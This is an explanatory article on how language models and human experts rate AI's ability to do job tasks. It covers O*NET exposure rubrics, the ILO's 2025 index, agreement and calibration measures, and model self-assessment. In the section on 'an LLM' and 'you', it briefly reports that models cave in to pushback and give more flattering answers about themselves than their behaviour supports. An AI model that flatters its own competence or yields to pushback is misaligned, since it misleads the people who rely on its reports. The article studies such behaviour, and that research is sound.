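# How language models rate their own competence at work tasks, and where human experts disagree

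## What is compared, and how agreement is measured

A language model is an AI system that responds to text with text. Economists, AI developers and employers want to know which parts of people's jobs these systems can do. Consulting human experts is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model instead. The model may rate a list of job tasks, estimate how many hours a person needs for one of them, grade finished work, or estimate its own chance of success. When human experts rate the same items, researchers can check how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

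How closely a model agrees with an expert depends heavily on the definition of agreement. A model can rank five pieces of work in the same order as an expert but score them all far lower, so an employer who relied on the model would reject work the expert would have used. Experts also make mistakes and often disagree with each other.

### Tasks, O*NET and exposure

Much of this research takes its tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists 1,016 occupational titles, has data for 923 of them, and describes their work in more than 19,000 short task statements. Its material comes from people who hold the jobs, occupational experts and analysts, job postings and, more recently, AI working with subject experts. In release 29.3, AI and subject experts together supplied new statements about drone technology for 55 occupations,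 according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

The task statements are broad. In the Voorhees Center's *23 2011.00 Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a profile built on O*NET data, one statement covers preparing legal documents of every kind from briefs to wills, and another covers investigating the facts and law of a case. A rater who sees only such a statement has to imagine which document is meant, how long it is, and who it is for. Nobody could attempt the task as stated, either. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, therefore had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write "task instances", self-contained scenarios of about 150 words. Before rating any answers to an instance, workers checked that it was realistic and typical, and the researchers replaced instances that failed.

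The best-known way to rate O*NET tasks is by their exposure to AI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, call a task exposed if access to a large language model (LLM), or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters choose between three main labels. E0 means no exposure, E1 means that the LLM alone would halve the time, and E2 means that the LLM would need additional software to do so. The authors then compute three shares for each occupation:

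$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \cdot E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

The measure does not distinguish between an exposed task that may disappear from a job and one that the same worker may do more of, and it does not forecast job losses. The paper that introduced it also describes the threshold of one half as somewhat arbitrary. To include more tasks, Mertens and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 look for time savings of at least 10%, and 11,768 of 18,786 tasks (62.6%) qualified.

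Other researchers mean something stricter by "AI can do it". Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, reserves a score of 100 for tasks that a current frontier model with typical tools can carry out from end to end at a professional standard. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) splits each task into subtasks and combines three ratings of them: the percentage of time AI could save (A), whether AI could complete the work alone (B), and whether a person keeps a durable advantage (C). With all three on a scale of 0 to 100, the composite is

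$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[A + B + (100 - C)]$$

Suppose AI could save 60% of the time on a task but could not finish any part of it alone, and people keep an advantage throughout. The composite score is (60 + 0 + 0)/3 = 20, which is low even though the task passes the exposure threshold of a 50% time saving. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) instead estimates exposure by simulating the work, then compares the result with ratings from a rubric. Because their measures differ, two studies can report different shares of "tasks AI can do" even if they agree on the facts.

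### Four questions about one case summary

One can ask a language model four questions about a work task, such as a paralegal drafting a summary of a case file for a supervising lawyer. The word "difficult" means something different in each question.

| Question | What the answer is about | The case summary is difficult if... | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do this task? | AI systems, and tasks of this kind | current systems seldom produce a usable one | attempts by AI systems |
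| How long does it take a person? | A human worker | reading and condensing the file takes many hours | a clock |
| Is this output acceptable? | One finished summary | its faults are hard to spot, or the standard is high | a second expert, or what happens when the lawyer relies on it |
| Will I succeed? | The model that is answering, on this file | this particular model is likely to get it wrong | the model's own attempt |

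A task's difficulty for a person can differ from its difficulty for a model. A very long file may take a paralegal two days and a model a minute. A three-page ruling with a double negative in the key sentence may take the paralegal only twenty minutes, but the model may report the opposite outcome. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports measurements of this difference on simpler tasks. The 23 models averaged 100% accuracy on addition, which behavioural economists traditionally treat as demanding for people. Counting the zeros in a large grid is less demanding for people but remained hard for the models.

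Some researchers therefore ask separately how difficult a problem is for models and for humans. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rates each problem's difficulty for a typical LLM and, in an independent run, for a typical college graduate. Models do not reliably estimate difficulty for humans accurately. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates with the known difficulty of exam questions and found that the estimates were bunched together and too low, so the models overrated the students.

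The answer to each question depends largely on its wording. Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, summarising a medium-length document counts as direct exposure, but summarising one longer than 2,000 words falls under E2 because it needs additional software. Whether the LLM alone can do the paralegal's task therefore depends on the length of the file.

Mertens and colleagues score finished work on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would receive it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that the output needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 that it is useful after editing. A 7 is the lowest score for work that is usable without edits. An 8 means that the output is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. Researchers often report only the share of outputs that score 7 or higher.

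Asking a model whether it can solve a problem requires a rule for what counts as solving it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let a model try each problem five times. They count an open-ended mathematics problem as within the model's ability if at least one attempt is right, but they require three right attempts for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier. A model that expects to be right one time in three could truthfully answer yes under the first rule and no under the second.

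### "An LLM" and "you"

GPT-4 applied the exposure rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to all the O\*NET tasks. Its ratings are judgments about a class of tools, like those human annotators gave with the same rubric, and not its opinion of its own abilities. Under the rubric, the rater considers "the most powerful OpenAI large language model", and "you" means an imagined worker of average expertise who has access to that model. At the time of labelling, Eloundou and colleagues had models from the GPT-3.5 family in mind for the rubric, not GPT-4.

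In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed a model a programming problem, told it not to solve it yet, and asked for a percentage answer to "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly". The same model attempted the problem in a separate run. This is a self-report in the strict sense because the answer is about the model that gives it, and that model's attempt can prove it wrong. By the same standard, a model's verdict on a finished summary is a self-report only if that model wrote the summary.

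*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". It did this across nine evaluations of model behaviour, mostly of conduct such as caving in to pushback, with one on capability. Models gave more flattering answers when the question said "you" instead of "AI agents", but those answers did not match their behaviour any better. Ratings of "an LLM" therefore can't be used to establish whether models overrate themselves.

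### Experts and outcomes

The experts in these comparisons know quite different things. Mertens and colleagues recruited US workers through the online platform Prolific and required at least six months in the occupation. They did not tell the workers that AI had written the answers they rated. After checking for inattention, implausible time estimates and contradictory answers, the researchers discarded about 43% of the initial data and collected replacements. A legal worker recruited this way knows what a lawyer will accept in a case summary but may have little idea what an LLM can do with a long file.

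Eloundou and colleagues relied on AI specialists: themselves and experienced annotators who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models for OpenAI. They concede that this group was not occupationally diverse and that the annotators mostly did not know which occupations a given work activity belonged to. This matters for activities such as executing a sale or other financial transaction, which a gambling cashier does in person and an online merchant does entirely on a computer. Another group is labour-market specialists, such as economists who study automation, who can compare many occupations but seldom do the daily work of the one being rated.

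A model's self-report can thus differ from an expert rating, and both can differ from the outcome, meaning what happened when a person or a model attempted the task. Outcomes are easy to measure in programming. Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with tests that a solution passes or fails, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A case summary has no such test. The closest thing to an outcome is whether a competent lawyer accepts it, which is again an expert rating. The time a task takes could be measured with a clock, but the durations in the survey by Mertens and colleagues are the workers' own estimates, and in the main survey the workers gave them after seeing the AI's answers.

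When a model and an expert disagree and there is no outcome to check against, we cannot tell which of them is wrong. Gan therefore does not treat the average human score as ground truth, and Eloundou and colleagues do not treat their annotators' ratings as ground truth either.

### Comparing two sets of ratings

Let $x_i$ be the model's score for item $i$, and $y_i$ the expert's score for the same item, with $n$ items in all. For labels such as exposed and not exposed, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both raters:

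$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of items with the same label}}{n}$$

It looks impressive too easily when one label dominates. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, the humans mark about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 marks about 14%. Two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 75% of tasks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, in the form that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies to language models:

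$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

When chance agreement is 75.2%, an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found some sets of ratings with high percentage agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero.

For numerical scores, most studies report a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line:

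$$r = \frac{1}{n} \sum \left( \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s_x} \cdot \frac{y_i - \bar{y}}{s_y} \right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each rater's scores spread around the average. The Spearman correlation, $\rho$, is the same formula with each score replaced by its rank, so it registers only order. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, it reduces to

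$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Both run from −1 to 1. Pair accuracy measures order more directly. Lyu and Thompson (2026) use it in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* to audit 33 model graders (language models set up to score finished work). They take every pair of answers to the same task that a worker scored differently. A pair counts as 1 if the grader orders it as the worker did, 0 if the grader reverses the order, and ½ if the grader gives both answers the same score. Guessing yields 0.5 on average.

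None of these measures of order registers whether the scores are too high or too low. For that one needs the mean bias, the model's average score minus the expert's:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)$$

Positive and negative errors can cancel in this sum, so some studies add the mean absolute error, which averages the size of the differences and ignores their sign. Where a cut-off $\tau$ separates usable from unusable work, one can also compare acceptance shares:

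$$\text{acceptance share} = \frac{\text{number of items scored } \tau \text{ or higher}}{n}$$

Lyu and Thompson illustrate the difference with an example similar to the paralegal's task. A worker and a model each score five AI-written case summaries on the 1-to-9 scale, with the cut-off at 7.

| | Summary A | B | C | D | E | Average | Acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 60% |
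| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0% |

The order is identical, so the Spearman correlation and the pair accuracy are both 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1, because subtracting 4 from every score leaves the points on a straight line. But the mean bias is −4, and the model accepts none of the three summaries that the worker would use. The lawyer can use the model's scores to pick the best of the five summaries, but they would lead her to the opposite conclusion from the worker's scores about whether AI can take over this task.

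In this case, adding 4 to the model's scores would correct them. But we can find that number only by collecting the worker's scores, and it may differ from task to task. Lyu and Thompson show algebraically how little the order within tasks constrains the scores. If we replace every score $x$ in task $t$ with $a_t x + b_t$, where $a_t$ is any positive number, the order within the task stays the same, and we can choose $b_t$ to give the task any average.

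If we add a second task to the example, on which the worker gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model gives 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, the two still rank the items within each task in the same order, and the mean bias over both tasks is zero. But the worker thinks AI does the case summaries well and the second task badly, while the model's ratings show the opposite. The Pearson correlation across all ten items is −0.33. Comparing tasks or occupations therefore requires checking agreement on their averages.

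Even on a single task, a model with a mean bias of zero can have the wrong acceptance share. A model that gives all five case summaries a 7 has the same average as the worker, but it accepts 100% of them while the worker accepts 60%. This error occurs easily when scores cluster near the cut-off.

Some coefficients are designed to measure agreement on both order and level. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance, and when applied to scores, it is lower if one rater is consistently harsher. A rank correlation considers only order, so reporting both helps show whether raters disagree about order or level. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, both measures were almost equally low for some of the criteria on which three model graders disagreed. The graders therefore differed about which answers were better, and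 rescaling their scores would not have removed the disagreement.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

When a model predicts its own success, the comparison is between a probability $p_i$ and an outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the model completed task $i$ and 0 if it failed. The calibration gap is the difference between the success rate the model predicts and the one it achieves:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum o_i$$

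A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence this way. A model is fully calibrated only if its confidence matches its success rate at every level, which a gap of zero does not guarantee. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a confidence of 0.7.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome:

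$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, since every prediction is off by exactly one half.

Discrimination is a matter of order again: does the model give higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail? The usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves a cut-off down through the probabilities and plots, at each point, the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it. The area underneath equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. With $S$ successes and $F$ failures,

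$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{S \times F}$$

This is pair accuracy with outcomes in place of expert scores. A value of 0.5 is what guessing achieves, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It predicts a 0.9 probability of success for the five it completes and 0.7 for the five it fails. In all 25 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher probability, so the AUROC is 1. But the average prediction is 80% and the model completes only 50% of the tasks, a calibration gap of 30 percentage points. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.49)/10 = 0.25, the same score the model would get by predicting 0.5 for every task.

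The constant forecaster has no calibration gap on these ten tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5. Although the Brier scores are equal, the first model is much more useful in practice, because someone who has seen a few outcomes can correct it by reading 0.9 as "yes" and 0.7 as "no". The constant forecaster can't be corrected this way because it gives every task the same number.

Without the correction, good discrimination may have no practical value. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid one dollar for a correct solution and cost one dollar for a wrong one. On those terms, it makes sense to accept whenever the chance of success is above one half. The model in the example would accept all ten tasks and make no profit, whereas a cut-off of 0.8 would have earned it five dollars.

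A model can attempt about the right share of problems without reliably identifying which ones it can solve. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether to solve mathematics problems itself or pass them to a stronger system. After one kind of training, it chose to solve 82.4% of them, almost exactly the 81.8% that it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, compared with the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had attempted every problem.

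### What noisy expert ratings do

Two paralegals with the same standards will not give every summary the same score, and one paralegal may give a summary a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Friday. Suppose that each expert score is the quality of the work plus a random error, $y_i = q_i + e_i$, that the errors average out to zero, and that they have nothing to do with either the quality or the model's score. The reliability $R$ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality:

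$$R = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

The correlation one observes between model and expert is then smaller than the correlation between the model and true quality:

$$r(x, y) = r(x, q) \times \sqrt{R}$$

Random error in an expert's ratings lowers every measure of rank agreement, because no model can predict that error. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, a model that correlates at 0.8 with true quality will correlate at 0.57 with the ratings, and even a perfect grader cannot get above 0.71.

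Noise does not push the mean bias up or down, however. This bias is the average of $x_i - y_i$, which equals $x_i - q_i - e_i$, and the errors cancel as the number of items grows. In a small sample, noise only makes the estimate less precise. If a model's scores average two points below the workers' over thousands of outputs, random inconsistency among the workers cannot be the reason.

A bias shared by the workers could be a problem. If everyone on a survey platform rates one point too high, the model looks one point harsher than it is, and collecting more ratings from the same platform will not reveal the bias. The ends of the scale also cause some trouble, because a summary that deserves the top score of 9 can only be rated too low.

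Lyu and Thompson point out that acceptance shares need separate care even when the errors average out to zero. For example, if every summary in a batch deserves a 6 and the cut-off is 7, the correct acceptance share is zero. A worker who is equally likely to give each summary a 5, a 6 or a 7 still gives an average score of 6, but accepts a third of the batch. When most of the work is slightly better than the cut-off, the same noise lowers the share.

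Noise limits how high a correlation any predictor can achieve. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this ceiling for each behaviour they measure by simulating how well a perfect predictor would correlate with rates that contain sampling error. They then report the observed correlation as a fraction of the ceiling, and drop cases with too little reliable variation to predict. Averaging many task ratings into one score for an occupation cancels part of the noise, so the correlation between model and humans can rise even if neither has judged any single task better.

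Another common yardstick is how well humans agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* counts a model grader as human-like if its average kappa with the human raters lies within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on how the human ratings are represented. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) contrasts scoring the model against a single label pooled from all the human raters with treating the model as one more rater and comparing it with each person in turn.

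Comparing a grader with one person instead of with the average of several can change the result. If each person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. A grader that tracked true quality without error would correlate at 0.71 with one person and at 0.87 with the average of three. Even a grader with noticeable faults can therefore agree with the pooled label better than people agree with each other, because pooling removes some of the noise in individual ratings. Selecting items on which people disagreed also distorts the comparison, because human agreement on those items will be low by construction. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* deals with this by using one group of raters to sort the items and another to measure agreement.

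## Model and human ratings of whether AI can do a task

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues introduced the method of having a language model rate O\*NET tasks for exposure to AI. They also had people label the same work with a nearly identical rubric, which provided an early test of the method.

### How the 2023 study obtained its ratings

Under the rubric, raters consider a language model that works only with text, takes in about 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless someone supplies them. Directly exposed work (E1) includes writing or editing text or code, translating, and answering questions about a document. Raters label a task E0 if it requires a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrating something in person. For E2, the additional software does not have to exist, as long as it is "easy to imagine". E3 covers tasks that need a system able to view or create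 images, but the researchers merged it into E2 for all their analyses.

An E2 label therefore depends on what software the rater imagines could be built, as well as on what the rater knows about AI. Two people can agree about what current models do and still label a task differently, because only one of them thinks the missing software would be easy to build.

The human raters and GPT-4 rated slightly different material. O\*NET links many of its task statements to broader "detailed work activities", 2,087 in all, and the human raters mainly labelled these. The authors labelled the activities that clearly required physical effort or manual skill, and annotators with experience of GPT models labelled the rest, along with a subset of the tasks. The authors then applied the activity labels to the tasks linked to them. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks directly, each paired with its occupation. This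 mismatch probably explains only a little of the disagreement, because agreement stayed about the same when the authors chose the human label that matched GPT-4's wherever one existed. They eventually collected extra human labels for tasks on which the human raters and GPT-4 differed strongly.

Before the full run, Eloundou and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4's version of the rubric so its answers would better match a sample of labels they had made themselves. They left the human version alone because they did not want to steer the annotators. The adjustments were slight, but they mean that the published agreement is not between two independent sets of ratings.

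### Why 81% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.22

The study reports how often GPT-4 and the human raters gave a task the same label, and how strongly their scores correlate. The last two columns give averages for tasks.

| Measure | Same label | Pearson correlation | Human average | GPT-4 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α: direct exposure only (E1) | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| β: E1 plus half of E2 (main measure) | 65.6% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
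| ζ: E1 plus all of E2 | 82.1% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The first row looks contradictory only because direct exposure is rare. We can use the two averages and the 80.8% agreement to estimate how 1,000 tasks divide up.

| | GPT-4: directly exposed | GPT-4: not directly exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: directly exposed | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| Humans: not directly exposed | 91 | 759 | 850 |
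| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the agreement between GPT-4 and the humans is on the 759 tasks that neither labeled as directly exposed. The humans gave that label to 150 tasks, and GPT-4 gave the same label to only 49 of them, about a third. A rater who never used the label would agree with the humans on 85% of tasks, which is more often than GPT-4 did.

The correlation gives no credit for this kind of agreement. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of tasks that each rater labels as exposed and $b$ is the share that both do, the Pearson correlation for a yes-or-no label is

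$$r = \frac{b - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \frac{0.049 - 0.15 \times 0.14}{0.124} \approx 0.23$$

which matches the published 0.22 apart from rounding. The subtraction removes the overlap that two unrelated raters would have by chance, here 21 tasks in 1,000.

On ζ, the percentage agreement is almost the same, but about half of all tasks now count as exposed, so chance alone would produce only 50% agreement, which is why the correlation is three times as high. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 finds some exposure where the humans find none in about 135 of every 1,000 tasks, and the reverse happens in about 45. GPT-4 was much more likely than the humans to rate additional software as able to halve the time a task takes.

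The main measure, β, has the lowest percentage agreement because two ratings match only if they use the same one of three labels. Its correlation is fairly high because E1 and E2 differ by only half a point. GPT-4's β scores under two versions of the prompt correlate at 0.71, not far above their 0.59 correlation with the human ratings. For direct exposure, GPT-4's scores under the two prompts correlate at 0.61, far above their 0.22 correlation with the human ratings.

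The conclusions depend far more on how E2 is treated than on who rates the tasks. According to the human labels, 3% of US workers have over half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% do when additional software is included. In the 2024 journal version, Eloundou and colleagues put the corresponding shares of jobs at 1.8% and just over 46%.

### The ILO's 2025 index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, later combined model ratings with those of workers and labour-market specialists. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) started from the 29,753 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 scored each task from 0 to 1, where 1 means that generative AI could do it without a human operator. This is a stricter standard than halving the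 time a task takes. All three models gave clerical tasks high scores, but they differed enough on other tasks that the researchers could not tell which model to rely on.

The researchers surveyed workers in Poland. Each respondent used a slider to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as professionals or craft workers. After removing people who mostly answered "don't know", they had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks from 1,535 workers.

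For 91.5% of the tasks, these workers did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. The occupational groups are very broad. Actors and accountants are both "professionals", so an accountant might have to judge whether AI could develop an actor's concept of a role. Half the respondents had never used generative AI, although they read a short description of it before rating the tasks. Frequent users gave higher scores, as did people who knew the task. Gmyrek and colleagues considered giving some respondents' ratings more weight but decided against it, partly because they could not tell whether someone who expects AI to transform their profession is well informed or simply anxious.

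Specialists from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The researchers chose specialists who knew labour markets, reasoning that technology experts tend to overstate what technology can do in workplaces. The specialists saw the workers' average score for each task and either kept it or entered their own. Seeing the average first may have pulled their scores towards it, in which case the recorded differences understate how much the two groups disagreed.

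Finally, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 arbitrated between the two human scores for each of the 608 tasks. Each model received both scores and proposed an adjusted one with a justification. To keep the models from defaulting to the specialists' scores, the prompt described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the specialists as having "more theoretical knowledge of technology and labour markets". The two models' adjusted scores correlated at 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 on only three tasks.

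The 0.96 figure measures agreement between two models that were given the same two human scores. If each model had merely picked a number between those scores, the models' ratings would probably still have correlated strongly, regardless of how well either could judge the task. We can therefore infer very little from the figure about whether a model would rate tasks as people do without seeing their scores.

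The same caution applies to the rest of the index. The two models adjusted the other 2,253 survey scores based on similar tasks among the 608, and the researchers then built a prompt that let GPT-4o score new tasks from examples. On tasks held back for testing, its scores correlated at 0.90 with the arbitrated scores and at 0.80 with the model-extrapolated scores. This shows that the method can reproduce its own earlier results. At the end, the researchers themselves reviewed 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since the ILO's 2023 index, and settled the 64 most contested by group discussion.

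### Which tasks people and models disagree about

The ILO's examples of large revisions show how the disagreement varies with the kind of work.

| Task | Workers | Specialists | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
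| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Organising leisure activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

In all six cases, the arbitrated score is closer to the specialists' score than to the workers', despite the wording of the prompt. Gmyrek and colleagues selected these tasks because the revisions were unusually large, so these six cases do not show how often the models' arbitrated scores were closer to the specialists' overall.

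**Manual work.** The specialists consistently scored the tasks of craft workers, machine operators and farmers lower than the workers did. The clearest case is welding, which the workers' average put almost halfway to full automation, while the specialists gave it 0.05. GPT-4o's justification was that tools like ChatGPT cannot carry out physical work. Some respondents may have been thinking of industrial robots, even though the survey explained what generative AI is. "Don't know" answers were twice as common in manual and technical occupations.

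The AI specialists in the 2023 study largely agreed with GPT-4 about manual work, so the disagreement there is mainly between the surveyed workers and the other raters. In occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, the specialists found some exposure in 9% of tasks and GPT-4 in 8%. Neither found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including stonemasons and short-order cooks.

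The ILO's specialists raised some scores for clerical and professional work and lowered others. They tended to raise scores for tasks with a clear structure, such as household budgets. The 2023 index, which relied on GPT-4, gave scores as high as 0.9 to clerical tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments. After two years of practical experience with the tools, Gmyrek and colleagues judged those scores too optimistic, since much of this work still takes substantial human effort.

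In the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, whether GPT-4 or the human raters found more exposure depends on the occupation and on how exposure is defined. For occupations that require at least four years of preparation, such as lawyers and pharmacists, the humans rated 23% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 only 13%. When tasks that need additional software are also counted in full, GPT-4's figure is higher than the humans', at 76% against 63%. For occupations that need up to a year's preparation, such as bank tellers, GPT-4 rated 12% of tasks as directly exposed and the humans 7%. The differences in direct exposure cancel in the average over all occupations, which is 14% for both raters, so GPT-4's bias is not visible in that average.

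Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to give lower ratings than the human raters near the highest levels of exposure. But GPT-4's highest β score for an occupation was 1.00, while the humans' highest was 0.84. With E2 counted in full, GPT-4 labelled 86 occupations as completely exposed and the humans labelled 15.

The pattern may come largely from how one sorts the data. Occupations with the highest human scores include some that the human raters overrated by chance, and a second rater will tend to score those lower. Likewise, people will usually give lower scores than a model to the items that the model rated highest. In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), seven people and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rated how closely 50 pairs of technological capabilities and human abilities are related, on a scale from 0 to 4. The people generally gave higher scores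 than the model, but on the seven pairs that the model scored 3 or higher on average, their scores were 0.47 points lower than the model's.

**Meetings, rules and existing software.** Eloundou and colleagues did not study the causes of disagreement rigorously, but they list some places where people and model tended to get "stuck":

- tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits
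- tasks such as counselling and making decisions, where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy
- tasks such as making reservations, where other software already does the job

The rubric contains an example of each kind. In a contract negotiation, a model could propose a settlement if both parties wrote down their positions, but they would first have to agree to work that way. In prescribing medication, it could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor would still have to decide. Restaurant reservations can already be made online, and it is unclear how much more time a language model would save. The rubric labels all three E2, yet raters still had trouble with similar tasks. To settle such cases, raters need to know whether to assume that people, regulations and office software stay as they are, and knowing more about AI would not help with that.

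### How far experts agree with each other

The 2023 study reports how closely people agree with GPT-4 and how closely GPT-4 agrees with itself, but not how closely people agree with each other. So a correlation of 0.59 might be close to the best any rater could achieve, or well below it. Two studies of AI experts give some idea of how much human raters differ.

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes an exercise that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran in July 2022. Twelve computer scientists rated their confidence that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks, from 0% (it cannot) to 100% (it can). The tasks came from German and US tests that certify people for work in six occupations. The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the task. On each of nine tasks, at least seven experts agreed. They thought that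 AI could do four of these tasks but not the other five. The OECD calls this level of agreement full consensus, even though up to five of the twelve experts could disagree. The remaining four tasks had no majority of that size.

The experts also differed in their general optimism. Across the same 13 tasks, the most sceptical expert's average confidence was 30% and the most optimistic expert's was 73%. The other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. An estimate of AI capability based on one expert could therefore be more than twice as high as an estimate based on another.

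In the discussion that followed, the experts traced much of this to the questions. Some had assumed a general-purpose system and others a specialised one that might cost more than a human worker. Several did not know enough about metalwork or cosmetology to say what the tasks required. One item called for a 3D model of an unspecified part. Tasks with short descriptions mostly received higher ratings, perhaps because a brief description leaves out difficulties. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of managing a briefly described manicure and a 19% chance of managing a chemical hair treatment described at length, although the manicure may simply be easier. If short descriptions inflate ratings, ratings of O\*NET's one-sentence task statements would be inflated too.

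The OECD tried again in September 2022 with nine of the tasks. It added videos and better job descriptions, and asked the experts to rate the separate capabilities each task requires. The experts found the capability categories vague and the scale confusing, and the results did not fully match those from July. Both rounds predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are more useful as evidence about expert judgment than about AI.

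*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) provides a larger and more recent set of expert ratings in WORKBank, a database built from O\*NET tasks. Between January and May 2025, 52 AI experts rated 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The experts were doctoral students and researchers in AI, or engineers with practical experience of language models. At least two experts rated each task on two five-point scales, one for how fully current AI agents could automate it and one for how much human involvement it would still need. Additional reviews limited the spread of each task's ratings.

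Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the ratings of capability and 0.51 for those of human involvement, clearly better than chance but far from perfect agreement, which would be 1. The choice of tasks probably made agreement harder. Shao and colleagues included only tasks that GPT-4o judged could be done on a computer, which removed the manual tasks that AI specialists find easy to classify.

WORKBank also has ratings from 1,500 workers of how much they would like AI to take over a task. These ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with the experts' ratings of capability, but there is no reason to expect what workers want to match what AI can do. On a five-level scale of human involvement, the two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, compared with 20% expected by chance. Workers generally wanted more involvement than the experts considered necessary. This does not show that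 workers underrate AI, because the difference mixes what people want with what they think AI can do.

### Can model ratings replace human ones?

Using a model has strong practical advantages. The ILO needed more than 1,600 people to rate about a tenth of the tasks in the Polish classification, whereas the models rated all of them. In the 2023 study, only GPT-4 rated every O\*NET task while seeing which occupation it belonged to. Researchers can also rerun a model when AI systems or task descriptions change, but few could afford to survey a large panel again each time.

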